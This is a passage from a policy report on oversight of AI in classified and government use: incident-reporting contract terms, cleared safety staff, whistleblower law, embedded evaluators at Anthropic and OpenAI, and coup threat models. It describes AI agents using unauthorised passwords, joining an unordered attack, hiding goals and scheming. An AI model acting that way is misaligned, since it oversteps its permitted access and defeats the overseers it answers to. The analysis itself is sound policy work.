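Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, saying that Hegseth had announced his decision before supplying the reasons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question, Foretek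 reports. Two days later the request was still undecided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon began moving to other models without waiting for the courts. The move was nearly complete by September, according to Emil Michael, who also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, Vincent reports. Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one of them withdraws or falls behind. But staff who had learned how Claude behaves have to start again with ChatGPT and Grok, and any hazard briefing written for Claude is out of date.

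The ruling may also affect what suppliers are willing to admit. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the company's openness counted against it. The decision concerns deliberate restrictions and doesn't penalise anyone for reporting an accidental fault. A cautious sales director could still decide to tell the Pentagon as little as possible about a model's limits.

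### Cleared engineers and safety researchers

One way to close the gap is for some of the developer's own staff to get security clearances and work with the government. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government use the company's models on classified networks, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The government could use the help, since it has struggled to recruit and keep technical experts, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

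OpenAI also runs its own "safety stack", the filters and other controls around the model. It delivers the model only through the cloud, which it says will let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines by using the model for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and outsiders can't check the claim without the full contracts.

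The published terms don't specify whom the cleared staff may tell when they see a fault. Suppose one of the safety researchers notices the model using passwords it was never given. Under the ordinary rules, she can tell the government's programme manager and any cleared colleagues with access to the same work. She can also tell the network analyst if the analyst has the right clearance and whoever controls the information agrees that the analyst needs to know. She can't give the classified details to the uncleared team that trained the model, although they are most likely to be able to fix the fault.

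She may believe the fault is an ordinary software bug with nothing secret about it. If the contract's classification guide doesn't cover the point, she usually has to wait up to 30 days for a decision, and the model could repeat the fault many times in the meantime.

She could try to get round this by suggesting to headquarters an experiment with long tasks and stray passwords, without saying why. The company would use its own model and invented files, so the result would look like its own information. But her choice of experiment could give away what she had seen, so she would be wise to get the idea approved first.

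The same difficulty weakens OpenAI's strongest remedy. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, but its executives would first have to learn of the violation, and the employee who witnessed it might be forbidden to tell them about it. The unpublished parts of the contract may provide for this situation. They may also explain what "in the loop" means, how many researchers there are, and whether those researchers can read the logs or stop a task.

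Uncleared staff might still learn something from OpenAI's filters. If the software counted the requests it blocked on a classified network, and the government released the totals, those staff would at least notice a sudden rise. They would be in much the same position as the Anthropic researchers who received only high-level metrics from the nuclear tests. OpenAI has not said whether any such figures leave the network.

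Cleared staff also pose a risk to the government, because each one is another person who knows something about the mission and works for a company with other customers.

### The framework the White House would not publish

On 4 August 2026 White House officials met AI companies to explain how they would carry out the voluntary reviews of advanced models that President Trump had ordered in June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the officials said they would not release the framework publicly. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that only participating companies would learn the details. These accounts describe the framework as private, which is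 different from classified.

Outside accounts differ on when companies are supposed to submit models for government review. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says the government encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, and excluded models anyone can download and modify. KEYT, a California television station, reports that people inside the companies were unsure which kinds of model the reviews would cover.

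The Semafor commentary argues, in partial defence, that there isn't much of a framework to hide yet, and that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help in attacking and defending networks, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. Others in Washington told KEYT's reporters that the administration was right to stay flexible while the technology changes so fast.

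These are good reasons to keep the test questions and results secret, but much weaker reasons to keep the procedure secret. An attacker would gain very little from knowing when a company must submit a model, how soon the company will hear about a fault and which of its staff it may tell, but the company's security team needs to know all three. Because the benchmarks are to be classified, a developer could hand over its model and hear only that the model had crossed a threshold.

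Semafor reported that firms outside the meeting might stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc". Democrats were still pressing the White House over the unpublished framework in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

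In July, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The administration has moved a little in that direction. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its new AI task force, said in October that developers must notify the government when problems arise and that the task force was considering how to verify their claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Kupor was describing what developers must tell the government, but they would also need the government to tell them when a model goes wrong in government use.

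### What to put in the contract

A government customer and a developer can settle much of this between themselves before the model goes live, mostly by agreeing on four terms.

| Term | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified incident notices | Each side tells the other quickly that something serious has happened with a named version of the model | Even a bare notice shows that the customer uses the model and had trouble with it |
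| Cleared safety contacts | The developer keeps named people whom the customer may brief in full | Salaries, slow clearances and more people who know the mission |
| Log retention | The customer keeps records of what the model did, for a fixed period | The logs are a detailed record of the mission, all in one place |
| Fault reports that omit the mission | Someone with access rewrites each fault so that the developer's uncleared staff can work on it | Skilled time, a delay for approval and the risk that the rewriting removes the cause |

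The Pentagon already has a template for the first term, its standard contract clause on cyber incidents. The clause has long required contractors that hold sensitive defence information to report an incident within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. These duties fall on the contractor, so a fairer version would also require the department to tell the developer when a model misbehaves on the department's network. The notice could be as short as "Serious fault in version 3, call your cleared contact."

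That only works if a contact is available to call. Round-the-clock cover takes about five people, and a small developer may not have that many safety researchers to spare. It could offer cover during office hours and a slower response at night, or share cleared staff with a cloud provider that already has them. The contract should list what the contacts may say to their uncleared colleagues and name who approves anything else within 24 hours.

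Storing logs costs little. To use invented figures, ten million requests a day at 10 kilobytes each come to 100 gigabytes a day, or 9 terabytes over 90 days, which fits on a single large disk. Guarding the logs is harder, because a thief could read three months of the customer's requests. The logs should therefore stay on the classified network, where the cleared contacts can search them when a fault appears.

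A fault report might look like this:

> This is unclassified fault report 7, on model version 3. While sorting a large set of files, the model found a password in a settings file and used it to log in to a machine it didn't need. This happened in 1 to 5% of runs, always after more than six hours of continuous work. We have reproduced it using the attached invented files. We now stop every run after four hours. Have you seen this in your own tests, and does anything else change in long runs? Please reply within 24 hours. We have left out the customer's identity and the task's purpose.

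The team that trained the model could start work on that at once. The "invented files" take the most effort, because somebody on the classified side has to build a harmless copy of the problem and check that the fault still occurs. Sometimes the fault occurs only with real intelligence reports, and then the cleared contacts will have to investigate it on the classified side.

The number of reports can also reveal something about the customer's work. Forty faults in a week, after months with two or three, would suggest that the customer had begun something big. The approving official could send urgent reports straight away and routine ones in monthly batches, though this would delay the handling of small faults by a few weeks.

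The developer should report in the same form. Its list of known faults for each version can leave out the training method, as a hazard briefing does. Companies will worry about losing the contract because of the list, and that worry is harder to dismiss after the Anthropic ruling. The government could agree not to treat a promptly reported, accidental fault as sufficient grounds to exclude a supplier. It would lose some leverage over careless companies, but it would learn about more faults.

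These duties should also continue after the contract ends. A developer may discover a fault in November that explains something its model did in July, after the customer has changed suppliers and wiped the old machines. The Pentagon has just moved most of its classified work off one company's models while fighting that company in court. During such a dispute, neither side is likely to volunteer anything the contract doesn't require.

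## Inspection, reporting and whistleblowing when few may know

Suppose the analyst who watches System 12, the invented model from the sample briefings, sees one of its accounts reading the email of a congressional committee's staff. Her briefing tells her to treat this as an intrusion and cut the link, so she does, but she doesn't know why it happened. The model may have malfunctioned, an official may have authorised a lawful search for a leaker, or someone who controls the model may be using it to spy on the people who oversee him.

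Security staff aren't allowed to know enough to check the systems they protect, so they have to rely on people with more access. The people who see the most generally work for the programme they are checking, while the most independent ones see very little.

### Who can look inside

A safety team can usually read a model's test results and logs and question the people who built it, unless the project is in a compartment the team can't access. But the team answers to the company's leaders, who also decide what it reviews. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company assesses serious risks from the models it has released, but only "in some cases" from those it uses internally.

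A project's leader can't overrule the board. Directors can in principle ask for almost any company record, but they mostly see what managers bring to meetings. Classified work also limits them, because a contractor can formally exclude uncleared directors from classified information. Those directors may then oversee a model without being able to ask what the government does with it. At OpenAI, a nonprofit has the final say on safety, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early warning signs that the nonprofit isn't overseeing the company as closely as it should.

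Government agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate their own agency and report to both its head and Congress. They would be the natural people to look into System 12. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed a network used by Senate staff investigating the agency's interrogation programme. A review board later recommended no punishment.

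The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry into operational plans, intelligence and some other secrets. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days that he has done so. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Private companies have no equivalent office.

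Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs what Congress learns about the Pentagon's special access programmes. The Secretary must notify the defence committees before a programme begins and then wait 30 days. The section also requires:

- a yearly report with a brief description, the milestones and the cost of each programme
- a yearly report on new programmes, with the reasons for creating them
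- normally, 14 days' notice before officials change a programme's classification or make classified information about it public

The Secretary may leave information out of these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. He gives the missing details of these waived programmes only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. That is at most 12 legislators, because the section counts two appropriations subcommittees separately.

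According to a note in the U.S. Code, the duty to send even the two ordinary yearly reports ended on 31 December 2021, although Congress may have restored it since. The note doesn't affect the duty to give notice before a programme begins. For special access programmes in nuclear security, a parallel section of the Code also allows the responsible official to waive the 30-day wait if he explains why to the same few leaders. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, Congress has barred the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the access to classified programmes that the defence committees had when the 2022 defence act became law.

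Section 119 doesn't require a notice when an existing programme adopts a new tool. If System 12 replaced 40 human analysts in a programme that Congress had known about since 2015, the programme would not count as new. The change might appear in a yearly report as a milestone or a fall in cost, if such a report is still produced.

The few legislators who are told may also be unable to judge what they hear. In 2003, after a secret briefing on surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff.

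Ordinary courts see a secret programme only if somebody brings a case, and the state secrets privilege can end the case, as it did for the workers at Groom Lake. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court regularly reviews classified surveillance, but it depends heavily on the government's own description. In 2009 the court learned that the National Security Agency had been checking new phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court had set. The agency's director explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

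Companies find it harder to keep secrets from a court. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit like this can force a company to hand over internal messages and test records, though a judge may seal trade secrets.

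The public learns only what others release or leak. An agency can answer a request for records by refusing to say whether any exist.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national-security lawyer, argues that AI makes this kind of oversight much harder. The outer box is the secrecy around national-security decisions. Most people can't see into it, so they rely on the officials, agency lawyers and legislators who can. The inner box is the AI system, whose users often can't tell why it gave a particular answer. When an agency relies on such a system, even these insiders can't fully explain the agency's decisions. They may be unable to show that a decision was lawful or competent, and the public has no way to discover this.

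Deeks wants Congress to pass a law, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require the President to approve the riskiest uses of AI and tell Congress about them. She also wants agency lawyers and technical experts to be more involved, and she looks to less common checks on the government, including allies and the companies that supply the models. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how limited a check suppliers are, since the Pentagon could move to other ones.

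Her proposal is open to several objections. Telling legislators about a system doesn't make them understand it, as Rockefeller's letter shows. Somebody also has to define the "riskiest" uses, and an agency would apply that definition in secret. People are opaque too. A commander may not know why he trusted one informant over another, whereas an investigator can rerun a model on the same inputs, change one of them and see whether the answer changes.

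That is an advantage of AI, but only if the agency has kept the inputs and the exact model version and lets the investigator use them. A law could require agencies to do both. Such a rule would be easier to define than a list of risky uses, and an inspector general could check compliance without judging the mission.

### The whistleblower's difficulty

The analyst could report what she saw System 12 do, but a lawful search for a leaker and an abuse of power could produce the same traffic. Whistleblower laws generally protect someone who reasonably believes she has seen wrongdoing, even if she is mistaken. But the analyst would struggle to form a reasonable belief about a programme she knows almost nothing about. Her manager may also tell her, and believe, that somebody authorised it.

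A researcher who is read in might know at once that no approved mission involves Congress. But she can't tell the analyst or a journalist, and she may need permission to tell her own lawyer. She is allowed to take the details only to someone with the right access and a lawful role in hearing complaints. Because few people are on the access list, the head of the project could probably guess who had complained.

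Contracts can have a similar effect in companies. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

The analyst's complaint doesn't have to prove abuse, though. She can give the times, accounts and machines involved and ask an inspector general to compare them with the approved uses of the model. The inspector general can then question the researcher, who doesn't have to volunteer anything.

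### Which laws protect a guard or a contractor

Under a 1998 law, people who work for an intelligence agency, including its contractors, can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the worker can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency's head and get instructions on how to protect the secrets involved. Later laws forbid reprisals, including revoking a security clearance.

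Officials can still block this channel. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, after the Justice Department advised that it wasn't an urgent concern. Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the companies that build the most powerful models, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower protections, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps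 in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

| Rules | What a worker can report | Would they protect a guard or contractor? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-agency channels | A serious abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity | Yes, if they work for an intelligence agency or its contractor | In force |
| Pentagon contractor law (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Gross mismanagement or lawbreaking on a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes, including a subcontractor's guard, but not for reports about an intelligence agency's activities | In force |
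| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Probably an incident responder on the payroll; probably not a gate guard; not a contractor | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Independent contractors, yes; an outside firm's guard, less clearly | A bill from May 2025 that does not appear to have passed |
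| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes, including the staff of contractors and suppliers, but the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place | Due to cover the AI Act from August 2026 |

The federal bill would do the most for security staff at American companies. It would protect someone who reported a danger even if no law had been broken, and an employer couldn't use a nondisclosure agreement to remove that protection. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

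For now, a guard employed by an outside firm at a commercial AI company in California has less protection than one at a Pentagon site or in Paris. Company policy may not help him much. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* tells contract staff to go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The guard's employer then has to decide whether to pass on a complaint that might annoy its client.

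### What companies could disclose about internal models

Outsiders would depend less on whistleblowers if companies had to report what their internal models can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a company treat the internal use of a powerful model much as it treats a release. Before staff began using the model, the company would test it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. It would also give cleared staff and the relevant government agencies a written description of the model's abilities and safeguards. A new board and a monitoring team would oversee who used the model and for what. The company would plan with the government for emergencies, and might get energy and better security in return.

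"Cleared staff" could include the night shift in the security operations room, but only if somebody put them on the list.

Kwon and Casper compared such aims with four sets of actual and proposed rules and found large gaps. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover internal use, but neither defines when a company is using a model "extensively", which is one of their triggers. The companies send regulators confidential summaries of the risks without the test data, and nobody independent checks the summaries. The EU's rules seem to cover systems that companies put into service for their own use, but they exempt systems built and used solely for scientific research. A proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code and model weights, but its penalties would apply only once a company released the system.

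All these regulators need information to know where to look, but they can get most of it only by looking. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see its monitoring data as it comes in.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up 15 questions for companies to answer. They would start with these four:

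- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

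Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could not easily verify these reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead. That seems optimistic for companies facing lawsuits or hoping to sell shares to the public. They also mention a better approach, in which METR directly assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

None of the 15 questions covers what a company has told the people who guard its models. A sixteenth question could cover which security roles have had a briefing on the current version's hazards, and when.

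### Could a small group misuse a secret system?

So far, the danger has mostly been an accident that nobody recognises in time. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with people who know exactly what the system can do and use it to take power. Kokotajlo makes a related case in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most mental work.) Their argument goes roughly as follows:

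1. AI systems will become able to do work that has always required many people, such as hacking, surveillance, administration and eventually fighting.
2. Those people have been a check on whoever leads them, because they could refuse an order, warn the victims or talk to the press.
3. The strongest systems will exist for months inside one company or agency before anyone else has anything similar, and a few people there will control them.
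4. Those few can make the systems loyal to themselves, perhaps in ways that later users won't notice.
5. If only the group knows what the systems can do, nobody else will find out in time to stop it.

So a handful of people could take or abuse power without needing anyone else's consent.

The second premise has good historical support. The Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Some evidence also supports the third premise. OpenAI seems to have kept o1's abilities secret for about ten months, and companies often use internal versions of their models that comply with any request, as Kwon and Casper note.

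The fourth premise is partly testable. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. So auditors with good access can find hidden loyalties, at least when nobody is trying hard to defeat them. But in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which suggests that plotters would also have trouble controlling their models and so couldn't rely on them in a coup.

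The first premise is the most doubtful. It is fairly plausible for hacking and surveillance, but governing a country against its will still takes a great many people. The argument matters even short of a full coup, though. Reading the email of a few congressional staff would take far fewer people and might be enough to weaken the committee's oversight.

The last premise depends on need-to-know rules. Kokotajlo adds that secrecy makes accidents more likely, since fewer experts can look for mistakes in a model that only a small team knows about. Security staff can be part of the check, because the group also needs the cooperation of an analyst who has had a hazard briefing and is authorized to cut the link herself.

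Charnock and colleagues take seriously the usual reply that openness helps thieves and speeds up the race between companies. If a company reported a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Details of its safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get round them. Merely showing that something works can sometimes help a rival. DeepSeek had a model comparable to o1 about four months after o1's release, although it may already have been well into the work by then.

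The theft argument is strong for weights and training recipes, but overseers seldom need to take copies of either. In 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball asked companies to disclose the new abilities of models still in development, the goals they train models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe. A thief couldn't build much from these disclosures. The racing argument is harder to answer because announcing new abilities would alarm a rival.

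Telling a few overseers in confidence avoids most of the racing problem. In the earlier invented example, adding ten overseers to the 40 people who know the full secret would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 3.9% to 4.9%. That small added risk seems acceptable, provided the overseers don't all work for the person they are checking. Telling ten more of the project's own staff would add the same risk but give much less protection against the project's leader.

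### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but for another organisation, are the most serious attempt so far to create such overseers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

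The agreements that followed differ a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of what OpenAI may withhold.

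| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they may see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Code, data and models relevant to four agreed claims about whether models subvert controls |
| What the company may keep back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it is technically unable to share, or whose release would threaten security or intellectual property, but not merely because it looks bad |
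| Whom they may talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest names |
| What they may publish | Their findings, without a veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence |

METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was in it, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing and can ask about it. The terms are tighter for what Apollo hears from staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

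Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

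Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI-safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

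The rule on conversations would matter most to security staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. For example, if an on-call responder had wanted to tell an outsider on 27 June that a worrying test was still running, he could not have done so under this rule without the company finding out. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but that works only if they already know whom to ask for.

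Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But those examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also excludes customer data from METR's access, which presumably includes what the Pentagon or an intelligence agency types into Claude. So METR could discover that a model was capable of spying on Congress, but it probably couldn't discover that a customer was using the model to do so.

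### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

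In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Those passages don't specify what the auditor may see, whom the auditor may interview or whether anyone may publish the results. The government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. OpenAI counts its four new agreements towards its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentions the accord in announcing METR's access, so very different arrangements can apparently qualify.

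The accord doesn't require the auditor to stay silent, but a company's contract can. The Indian Express reports that one contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company could apparently meet the accord's terms by hiring an auditor who reports only to the board committee. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is reasonable, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

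The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. A law could settle the auditor's access and right to publish, and should also cover urgent warnings. If an evaluator finds at midnight that a model is using stolen passwords, the analyst and the incident responder on duty need to know first. An agreement that lets the evaluator report only to a board committee, or publish only after months of review, would leave them uninformed. She should be free to call the security operations room at once, and the staff there should know who she is and that they may act on what she tells them.
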